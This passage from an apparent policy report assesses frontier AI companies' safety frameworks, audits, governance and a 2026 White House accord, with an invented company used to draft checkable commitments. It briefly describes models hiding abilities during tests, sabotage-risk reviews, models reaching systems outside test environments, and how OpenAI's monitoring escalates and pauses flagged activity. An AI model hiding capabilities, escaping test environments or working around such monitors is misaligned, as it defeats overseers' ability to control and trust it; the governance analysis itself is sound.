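The ceiling probably somewhat overstates what a leading company could do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can promise more, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select any that the graders set too high.

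G42 has the highest scores for a management risk committee (90%, against 25% for the next company) and for external audits (90%, against 75%). SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study. The scores may still be right, but a reader who wants to rely on them should look at the quotations first.

### The weakest areas

Companies do worst at looking for risks they have not already thought of. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for this, and the others scored at most 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of harm and have no process for finding others. Methods for this include open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI lists four categories and explains only in general terms how it would find others.

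Companies' statements of risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept, are nearly as weak, and every company scored below 25%. A full statement needs both a size of harm and a probability, for example "less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage". Most companies give neither, or only the size. xAI put its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gave no probability. OpenAI goes a little further in its 2026 framework. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it estimates how likely such harm is, but it does not state what likelihood it would accept.

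Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether a release broke the company's own standard. Staff inside the company may have the same difficulty.

The third weak area is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The median score for measures against this risk was 6%, and the highest was 30%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. OpenAI, at least, has since gone further. After a security incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it began to require automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI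 estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. No company's framework in 2025 included a concrete safety measure with a stated cost.

Independent oversight was also scarce. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver clearly gave a board committee authority over safety decisions. All twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

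That last result no longer holds for every company. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers of its risk reports to keep certain information confidential but otherwise lets them publish freely, including criticism of how the company treated them. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, so their 0% figure needs a date when quoted today.

### Do the standards of older industries fit?

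One objection is that the criteria come from industries very different from AI. A nuclear operator can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails. No comparable records exist of AI models helping people make weapons, so a company that published a precise probability might make a guess look more scientific than it is. Companies can also have reasons for leaving out a risk. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because, it says, research on how likely they are is still immature. That position is arguable, but a score based on coverage will tend to count it as a weakness.

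Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose an aspirational standard. They write that low scores are natural in a young field, but that regulators and investors may reasonably expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI needs more advance planning than aviation did, because aviation became safer by learning from crashes, whereas some AI accidents might be irreversible. Models may also improve too fast for safeguards to keep up, or hide their abilities during tests.

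The objection is strong against criteria that require numbers. It is much weaker against the governance criteria, because an internal auditor does not need a mature science of AI risk to check whether the company ran the tests it promised. It has little force against the peer ceiling, which shows what AI companies themselves have been willing to write.

The researchers do not settle whether a framework's main purpose is to help a company learn or to let outsiders hold it to account. Vague wording may be sensible in a framework meant for learning while the science is changing, but it defeats the purpose of one meant for accountability. The researchers conclude that the current documents suit learning better, but lawmakers have begun to rely on them for accountability.

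### What most frameworks have in common

Other reviews describe the frameworks without scoring them. METR's December 2025 comparison found that all twelve companies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine say when or how often they will test.

These counts look far better than SaferAI's scores because METR records whether an element is present, while SaferAI judges how much the company has committed itself to. For example, METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover the security of their weights, but SaferAI gives it 0% for security measures because xAI wrote only that it had put "appropriate information security standards" in place. A researcher can use METR's counts to show that an idea is widely accepted, but not that companies have carried it far enough.

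The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, has also published reviews of what frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues quote its description of the central difficulty as preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". They also report its argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This argument is credible as an account of the pressure on the Forum's members, but it also serves their interests.

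METR prints extracts from the European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, next to the companies' own words, making some mismatches easy to see. The code asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Microsoft's thresholds are qualitative. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to satisfy the code and calls its cyber tiers measurable, but the published descriptions contain no numbers. OpenAI sets the test scores that would suggest a new tier in advance but does not include them in the framework.

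OpenAI may soon have trouble with the other half of the requirement. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it announced that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is very close to OpenAI's description of its top cyber tier. If Astra belongs in that tier, OpenAI will need a higher one.

### The eight priority measures in late 2026

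OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own thresholds, and its 2026 framework explains how it meets legal duties. Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026. The entries below for the other companies are based on 2025 documents, and some of those companies may have changed their practice since.

| Measure | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | Other companies, 2025, from Stelling and colleagues | How common |
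|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | Tells its board about confirmed breaches of its policy that pose a material safety risk; public notice is optional | Has an incident response plan; reports to authorities where the law requires it and considers telling others | G42 and Amazon promise to share information about threats; most companies promise little | Partial |
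| Risk assessment before deployment | Publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Tests models covered by the framework before release | Most describe how they decide whether to release a model | Common |
| Whistleblower protections | Anonymous reporting, no retaliation, and no contracts that discourage public safety concerns | No section on this in the 2026 framework | G42, Microsoft and xAI make clear promises; most do not | Partial |
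| External assessment of testing | Outside reviewers judge its analysis, but it must use them only in some cases | "May" use independent evaluators | No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test methods | Rare |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | No promise to have one before each release | "May" seek independent opinions on a planned release | G42 promises yearly audits, but of whether it follows its framework | Rare |
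| Risk-focused governance | A responsible officer, plus a trust outside the board that receives risk reports | A safety advisory group and a board safety committee | G42 has a management risk committee; Microsoft mentions internal audit | Partial |
| Input and output filtering | Filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first version, with exemptions for trusted users | Automated detection, human review and investigations after release | Many list filters or monitoring without tying them to a level of capability | Common |
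| Intolerable-risk thresholds set by a third party | Sets its own thresholds | Sets its own tiers | Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk, but defines that risk itself | Absent in this form |

The common measures are ones that a company can run by itself, while the rare ones let outsiders influence its decisions or at least look closely at its work. Uuk and colleagues singled out incident reporting, pre-deployment audits and pre-deployment risk assessments as the three strongest of the eight measures, but only the risk assessments are common.

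Companies' practices differ in the details. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Anthropic does not tie its full risk reports to releases, so a new model may appear months before the next report. A separate analysis covers this gap only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

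Incident reporting is partial because it depends heavily on how a reportable incident is defined. OpenAI first determines whether the law requires a report, then considers whether to tell anyone else. A near miss outside the legal definition may therefore stay inside the company. OpenAI does sometimes volunteer information. It discussed the Hugging Face incident publicly and promised a technical report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes a section on incident response and disclosure.

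Anthropic has gone further than most companies on audits but kept a lot of discretion. It must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, can also require one. Since April 2026 the trust has also had to approve the reviewers, according to the company's update log (Anthropic, 2026). But reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may come after the decision. About once a year another outside body checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire examine models before release, adoption of external audits could rise from rare to partial.

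Governance is harder to assess, because a committee matters only if it can change a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the trust must approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway. At OpenAI, the board can reverse management's decisions, a power that Stelling and colleagues scored at 90%. But OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit, so it is less clear how the board would learn that something had gone wrong.

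Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted a third-party red line, though both say they want something like it. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties judged each developer's case for safety. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Neither company can create a third-party body alone, and Anthropic will not bind itself unconditionally to its own industry-wide recommendations while competitors ignore them. Instead, it has promised that if it has clear evidence that it is ahead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

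## Getting research findings into company policy

Very few people can change a frontier AI company's safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A finding from outside has to reach one of these people in a form they can use.

### The routes into a company

| Route | Who decides | Form the finding must take | What tends to get lost |
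|---|---|---|---|
| In-house researchers, and people who change employers | Company management | A working tool or draft policy text | Outside criticism, and results the company keeps private |
| Outside evaluators working under an agreement | The company, after reading the evaluator's review | A judgement on a particular model or report | Evidence the evaluator must keep confidential |
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | Shared technical guidance | Points on which members disagree |
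| Government institutes in the UK and US | The institute chooses its tests; the company chooses its response | Test results | Details too dangerous to publish |
| Standards bodies such as NIST and ISO | The body's own experts and members; companies choose whether to follow | General requirements that suit many organisations | Detail about frontier models, and time |
| Expert groups convened by governments | The experts draft, and the government accepts or rejects | The text of a rule or recommendation | The conditions under which the finding held |

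Research ideas reach companies most easily when the people who worked on them move there. The evaluator METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal behind many of today's safety frameworks, thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Someone who has worked on both a proposal and a company's policy can explain what the paper left out. But an employer also decides what its researchers may publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that AI publishing fell between 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding papers back from competitors.

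Outside evaluators see material that academics don't. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR and Anthropic have also disagreed in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR also published an updated review, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. Anthropic was probably responding to the criticism, but readers cannot follow the whole exchange because METR relied partly on non-public information.

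The Frontier Model Forum's influence is harder to see. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the Forum's technical reports, along with documents from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government, but the citations don't show what Google DeepMind adopted from these sources.

Government institutes give a developer results about its own model, as the British and American institutes did for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Three months later Moonshot released a successor with hacking material cut from its training data. Moonshot attributed the change to what it had seen in its own training runs, though the timing suggests a link to the institutes' results.

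Findings can also reach companies less directly, through standards bodies. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple model in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American agency NIST turn them into standards, and legislators write the standards into law. They add that these steps often overlap in practice. They hoped their 2023 survey would help adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an ISO standard, ISO/IEC 23894, to developers of general-purpose AI. Because both documents have to suit many kinds of organisation, a precise finding on a topic such as filter testing tends to become a general duty to manage risk, which each company must then make specific again.

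Governments also ask experts to draft text, as the European Union did for its code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the 2024 expert survey on safety measures, took part in the drafting. Uuk and colleagues state that the survey began before that work and was unrelated to it. Bommasani could have shared the survey's findings with the other drafters, but his participation does not show that the findings changed the code.

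### How the if-then rule spread

The best-documented case is the rule at the centre of most safety frameworks, which requires specified safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a threshold. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting several parties about such policies before it published its proposal.

The proposal asked a company to settle five things: which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, what protections it needs, how it will test for early warnings, whether it will pause if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its commitments. In one example, a model could help people make biological weapons. If the company could not stop users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as possible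 and develop no more models with that ability until its security improved.

METR's framework influenced Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic published first. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR's proposal appeared on 26 September. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that "inspired our approach", and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals had helped write the policy.

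Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter requirements at each level. At the third level, Anthropic said it would not deploy a model if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. The earlier White House promise of red-teaming did not commit companies to act on the results.

OpenAI came next, publishing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under its version of the rule, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The framework refers to responsible scaling policies and links to METR's post, so OpenAI clearly knew of METR's proposal, but it is less certain that OpenAI borrowed the design. The Federation of American Scientists points to the similar structure,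 which is good but indirect evidence that it did.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The first version cites METR's post, the Anthropic and OpenAI policies and British government guidance, and thanks METR for its expertise. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause work or take other steps, such as more precise testing. METR's influence on the framework is documented, but nobody can say how large it was because the framework cites four sources.

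Anthropic has since claimed credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar safety frameworks, writing that they did so "within a few months" of its own. It offers only the timing as evidence, and Google DeepMind took eight months.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. That August, METR noted that only three of them already had detailed policies. Government pressure is a competing explanation for each framework published after the summit. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic and write that many modelled their frameworks on its policy.

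Anthropic weakened the rule once it had to follow it. In February 2026 the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Williams and Freund also report that the company had a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

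Anthropic's main argument was that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. METR had raised this problem in 2023 and suggested that a company might continue its work in some scenarios if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including pushing hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

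### How the safety case reached AI companies

Safety cases come from older industries, where each one covers a particular use of a system in a particular setting. In Britain's offshore oil industry, for example, the government required operators to write a safety case for each installation after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator had to accept each safety case before the installation could operate.

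In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors adapted the idea of a safety case to advanced AI. They divided arguments that a model is safe into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Two months later, the term "safety case" appeared in Google DeepMind's first framework. At one level of protection, the company would use a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards must resist attack, and would deploy the model only after showing that they met it. The framework cites no source for the idea. Timing is the only evidence of a link to the March paper, and the company's staff could just as easily have known about safety cases from other industries.

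In the change log published with its policy, Anthropic described parts of the October 2024 version as "inspired by safety case methodologies", without naming a paper. The company would now have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It would no longer rely on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new risks or raise false alarms.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a practice risk report, which argued that its deployed models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. It published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. Regular risk reports followed in 2026. METR's criticism in May 2026 is a good example of the format's value. A written argument gives a critic more to work with than a list of completed tests, because the critic can test each step.

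AI companies have adopted the practice of arguing that their systems are safe, but without a regulator to judge the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and responsible officer normally decide whether the company's case is good enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a higher threshold.

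### Obstacles and possible remedies

The most basic problem for outside researchers is lack of access. Companies hold usage records, safety incident reports, internal test results and the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Outsiders mostly have press reports of incidents and a few collections of chat logs. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

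Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to companies' records. Verified academics would receive limited, privacy-protected samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Legal "safe harbours" would protect companies that share data and researchers who investigate in good faith. Strauss and colleagues expect the scheme to cost companies little because monitoring software already collects the records. That is plausible for collection, but removing personal details from millions of conversations would probably be expensive.

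Many findings are also too general to implement. Uuk and colleagues, for example, describe audits in which an auditor gets access to a tool for fine-tuning the model "or further appropriate technical means", which is too vague for an engineer to build much from. Researchers can help by attaching draft policy text, as METR did when it published sample language for every part of its 2023 proposal. They should also expect the details to go out of date. Anthropic removed several specific test methods from its policy after finding that new research could make them obsolete.

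Research is often slower than the companies it concerns. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Researchers can design tests that others can repeat on the next model, and publish the method before the full results. They can also assess what a company does over a fixed period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one month of risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

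Companies' own research favours some subjects over others. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found 67 company papers on these subjects (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6%).

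| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Behavioural risks, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

None of the behavioural papers covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering, although filters are among the safety measures that companies use most.

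These counts support a narrower claim than Strauss and colleagues' complaint that companies "severely neglect" such risks. Universities neglect them almost as much, and companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall (16% against 12%). The keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and the researchers left out system cards, in which companies report much of their testing. The citation figures are more worrying. Company research is cited far more per paper, and the companies' most influential safety work concerns training and testing models before release, so other researchers may follow their lead and neglect harms that appear later. Better access to data would help, as would grants for neglected subjects from funders with no stake in the companies.

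Company money and expertise may also influence which questions researchers ask. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews on AI policy from early 2024. Agenda-setting by industry came up in 15 of them, and "academic capture", or influence exerted through academics, in 10. The interviewers showed people a list of ways industry might influence policy, which may have raised these numbers. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning turned it against the public interest. The study documents a common worry among experts, but does not measure how far funding has changed research.

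Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. The AI Accountability Lab lists remedies from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules on contact between government and industry. A simpler first step for research on safety measures would be for every paper to disclose who funded it, who provided model access and whether the company could block publication.

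### The companies' case

Security is the best reason for limiting outsiders' access to models. At the strictest of Google DeepMind's 2024 security levels, people generally cannot reach a model's weights, so an auditor who wants to inspect the model's internals is asking for an exception to a safety measure. Anthropic has become more careful even with its own staff. Until July 2026 it promised fully unredacted risk reports to all employees with ordinary clearance, and it now promises them to at least 200 people. Auditors can work inside a company's secure systems, but this makes them more dependent on the company.

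Safety measures also have drawbacks, and some are hard to see from outside the company. Anthropic originally planned a full round of testing at least every three months. It moved to six months because the shorter cycle left its teams too little time to improve the tests. An outside expert might well have recommended testing more often. Wei and colleagues worry about industry influence, but they accept that regulators need this kind of practical knowledge.

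Strauss and colleagues mention that companies are also secretive because detailed records could expose them to lawsuits. The legal risk explains the companies' behaviour well, but it is a poor reason to keep evidence of harm from the public.

### From an audit finding to a specification

Most experts in the 2024 survey agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce risk. A company that accepts this finding still has to decide what kind of audit to buy, and the six companies now hiring auditors under the September 2026 accord face that decision.

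Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and its revenue should not come entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see a nearly complete risk report and assess its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions in the public version. But they review a periodic report rather than each release, and the policy sets no consequences for an unfavourable review.

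Larkfield, the invented company with the biology threshold, could adopt the following specification.

| Term | What Larkfield promises |
|---|---|
| Auditor | The board's safety committee chooses an outside body with no financial interest in Larkfield and pays the full fee in advance. |
| Access | The auditor can use the model with and without its filters, fine-tune it, read internal test results and incident reports, and question staff. All work takes place on Larkfield's secure systems, and the weights stay there. |
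| Timing | The auditor receives a near-final model at least 30 days before release, and the exact release version for the last ten. A later change to the model or filters means repeating the affected tests. |
| Scope | The auditor judges whether the model crosses the biology threshold, whether the safeguards work and whether Larkfield's own tests were sound. It writes at least 500 attack requests itself. |
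| Publication | The auditor publishes its verdict and main reasons before release. Larkfield can remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but the auditor may say whether the removals matter. |
| Bad result | Larkfield does not release the model until the same auditor has retested it and found that it meets the limit. Only the full board can override this, and it must publish its reasons before release. |

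Because the auditor is paid in advance, it keeps its fee even if its verdict is harsh, though it may still worry about being hired again. Larkfield could reduce that worry with a contract covering several releases. Early access limits the delay because the auditor can find most problems before the model is finished.

The number of requests matters because Larkfield's framework allows attackers to succeed on at most 5% of them. If 6 of 200 requests succeed, the measured rate is 3%, but the usual 95% range for the true rate extends above 6%. If 15 of 500 succeed, the measured rate is still 3%, but the range ends just below 5%. An auditor learns much less from 500 versions of the same trick, so the requests should use many different methods.

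Suppose Larkfield's own specialists succeed on 3% of their requests, but the auditor succeeds on 45 of 500, or 9%. The head of product objects that many of the answers contain only textbook biology. Before the test, Larkfield and the auditor had agreed on what would count as a dangerous answer and named an independent biologist to settle disputes. The biologist reviews the 45 answers and rejects 12 as harmless. That leaves 33 successes, or 6.6%, which is still above the limit. Larkfield retrains its filter, and the auditor writes 500 new requests, because a filter tuned to block the old ones could pass them without being any safer.

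## Writing a commitment that can be checked

Larkfield's agreement with its auditor has six detailed terms, but a company's public promise on the same subject is often a single sentence. Larkfield's might read: "Larkfield may consider external testing of its most advanced models, as appropriate." No outsider could show that Larkfield had broken this promise, because "may consider" lets the company decide against testing or never think about it, and "as appropriate" lets it decide when the promise applies.

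### The parts of a checkable commitment

A commitment is checkable if someone with no access to the company can tell, on a given day, whether the company has kept it. Such a commitment needs eight parts. The table shows how Larkfield could get each part wrong, and the entries in the last column together form one complete promise.

| Part | Weak wording | What goes wrong | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
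| Who acts | "The industry will work towards..." | Each company can wait for the others | "Larkfield's chief risk officer will..." |
| What triggers it | "for major new models" | Larkfield calls its next model a minor update | "before releasing any model with newly trained weights..." |
| What action | "may consider external testing" | Doing nothing keeps the promise | "have an outside body attack the model with its filters on..." |
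| By when | "in a timely manner" | The promise never falls due | "at least 14 days before release." |
| What evidence | "will keep robust records" | Outsiders see nothing | "Larkfield will publish the tester's name, the number of attacks and the number that succeeded." |
| Who verifies | "subject to internal review" | The team marks its own work | "The tester will confirm in public that the figures are complete." |
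| What follows a breach | "takes its commitments seriously" | A breach costs nothing | "If Larkfield skips the test, it will withdraw the model until the test is done." |
| How it may change | "may update this policy from time to time" | Larkfield deletes the promise the day before breaking it | "Changes take effect 60 days after Larkfield publishes them with its reasons." |

One weak part of a commitment can make the rest useless. If Larkfield promises to run 500 attacks on every "major" model, it can avoid running any by never calling a model major.

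Vague wording often reflects a real difficulty that the drafters could not resolve. In 2023, for example, the companies that made promises to the White House agreed to "work with industry peers and standards-setting bodies as appropriate" on ways to label AI-made sound and images. They could hardly have listed in advance every body that would matter. A better solution is to keep the flexibility but make its use visible. Larkfield could promise a test before every release "unless the safety committee decides otherwise and publishes its reasons within 14 days". Outsiders could then count the exceptions, though they still couldn't overrule the committee.

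The Seoul commitments of 2024 were better than most because they set a due date for safety frameworks and required companies to explain changes publicly. But they set no notice period, so a company could announce a weaker rule and release a model under it on the same day.

### Three recommendations from the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House, and much of the difficulty came from how the promises were written. They made three recommendations to the officials who negotiate such promises.

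A commitment should first state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The 2023 signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean hiring more staff or giving the team a veto over releases. Wang and colleagues had to turn such phrases into yes-or-no questions. When the drafters leave out the test, each grader has to invent one, and a company can then dispute the grade. Stating the goal matters too, because a company can produce all the required evidence without making anything safer.

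Wang and colleagues also recommend addressing each promise to named companies or to one layer of the supply chain, such as model developers or the businesses that build products on their models. The 2023 text gave the same duties to companies with very different businesses, so firms that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights.

Finally, the public should be able to verify the promise. Only one of the eight promises from 2023, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publishing the relevant information. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months on what it did for each promise, and especially on whether it did anything it would not have done anyway. They note that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse followed some of this advice.

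### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test of how far drafting has improved. It is formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the press also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is two pages long, and one page is signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

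Each company promised four layers of protection, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
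- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.

This is sensible as a list of measures, and it covers risk-focused governance and outside checks, two of the eight priorities from the 2024 expert survey.

The accord has no penalties. The signatories allowed for the measures to become law later, but wrote that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump named agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, including the Justice Department and the FBI, but Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts against companies for misleading the public.

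The internal controls are also meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. Outsiders have the best chance of checking this clause, because the victim of a break-in may notice it. But the companies promised only to have controls, so after a break-in a company could argue that it had kept its promise even though the controls failed.

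### The accord before and after its deadlines

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have the board committee meet.

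| Part | Text of September 2026 | After the December meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each company, with some duties for an internal team and a board committee | The same; no named officer |
| What triggers it | Training and deploying frontier models | Calendar dates; no link to a release or a dangerous capability |
| What action | Four layers, described in general terms | The same layers, plus minimum standards that each company sets |
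| By when | No dates | Dates for setting up the layers, but none for finishing an audit |
| What evidence | Reports to the board committee | A public plan for the controls; the rest can stay private |
| Who verifies | The auditor or evaluator checks the controls | The board committee also reviews whether the company is keeping the accord |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing |
| How it may change | Companies meet regularly to update standards; no procedure for changing the accord | The same |

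The dates are an improvement, because a company can put off an undated promise forever without breaking it. But of the five dated promises Stan lists, only the plan for the controls has to be public. A company could hire an auditor without naming it, and its board committee could meet without publishing anything.

Small changes in wording also matter. In September the outside auditor was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is a different job from checking the people who monitor them, and an auditor that did both would be checking its own work.

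News coverage can make a promise sound firmer than it is. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the dates "binding deadlines" and says the board committees are due by 31 January. The White House wrote only that the companies would aim for a meeting by then. LaCasse does add that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date.

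It can be unclear which company is making a commitment. Musk signed for xAI, but in December the White House listed xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Google likewise belongs to Alphabet. A promise about "the board" should therefore say which company's board.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are to cover. The September text at least gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This is convenient for both sides, but the government may hear about progress mainly through the industry's own association.

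The accord also repeats a fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 promises by holding different kinds of companies to the same terms. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, yet it made the same four promises as OpenAI. Those promises make sense for the models Nvidia trains, but a promise suited to its main business might cover who buys its chips. And no company can monitor other people's copies of an open-weight model "during deployment".

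Wang and colleagues suggest a public report after six months, which would be due on 29 March 2027. The report would have to separate new measures from existing ones, because OpenAI already had a board safety committee and Anthropic already used outside reviewers, so each could comply with part of the accord without changing anything.

### A partial welcome and several objections

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is probably the accord's most sympathetic outside commentator so far. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

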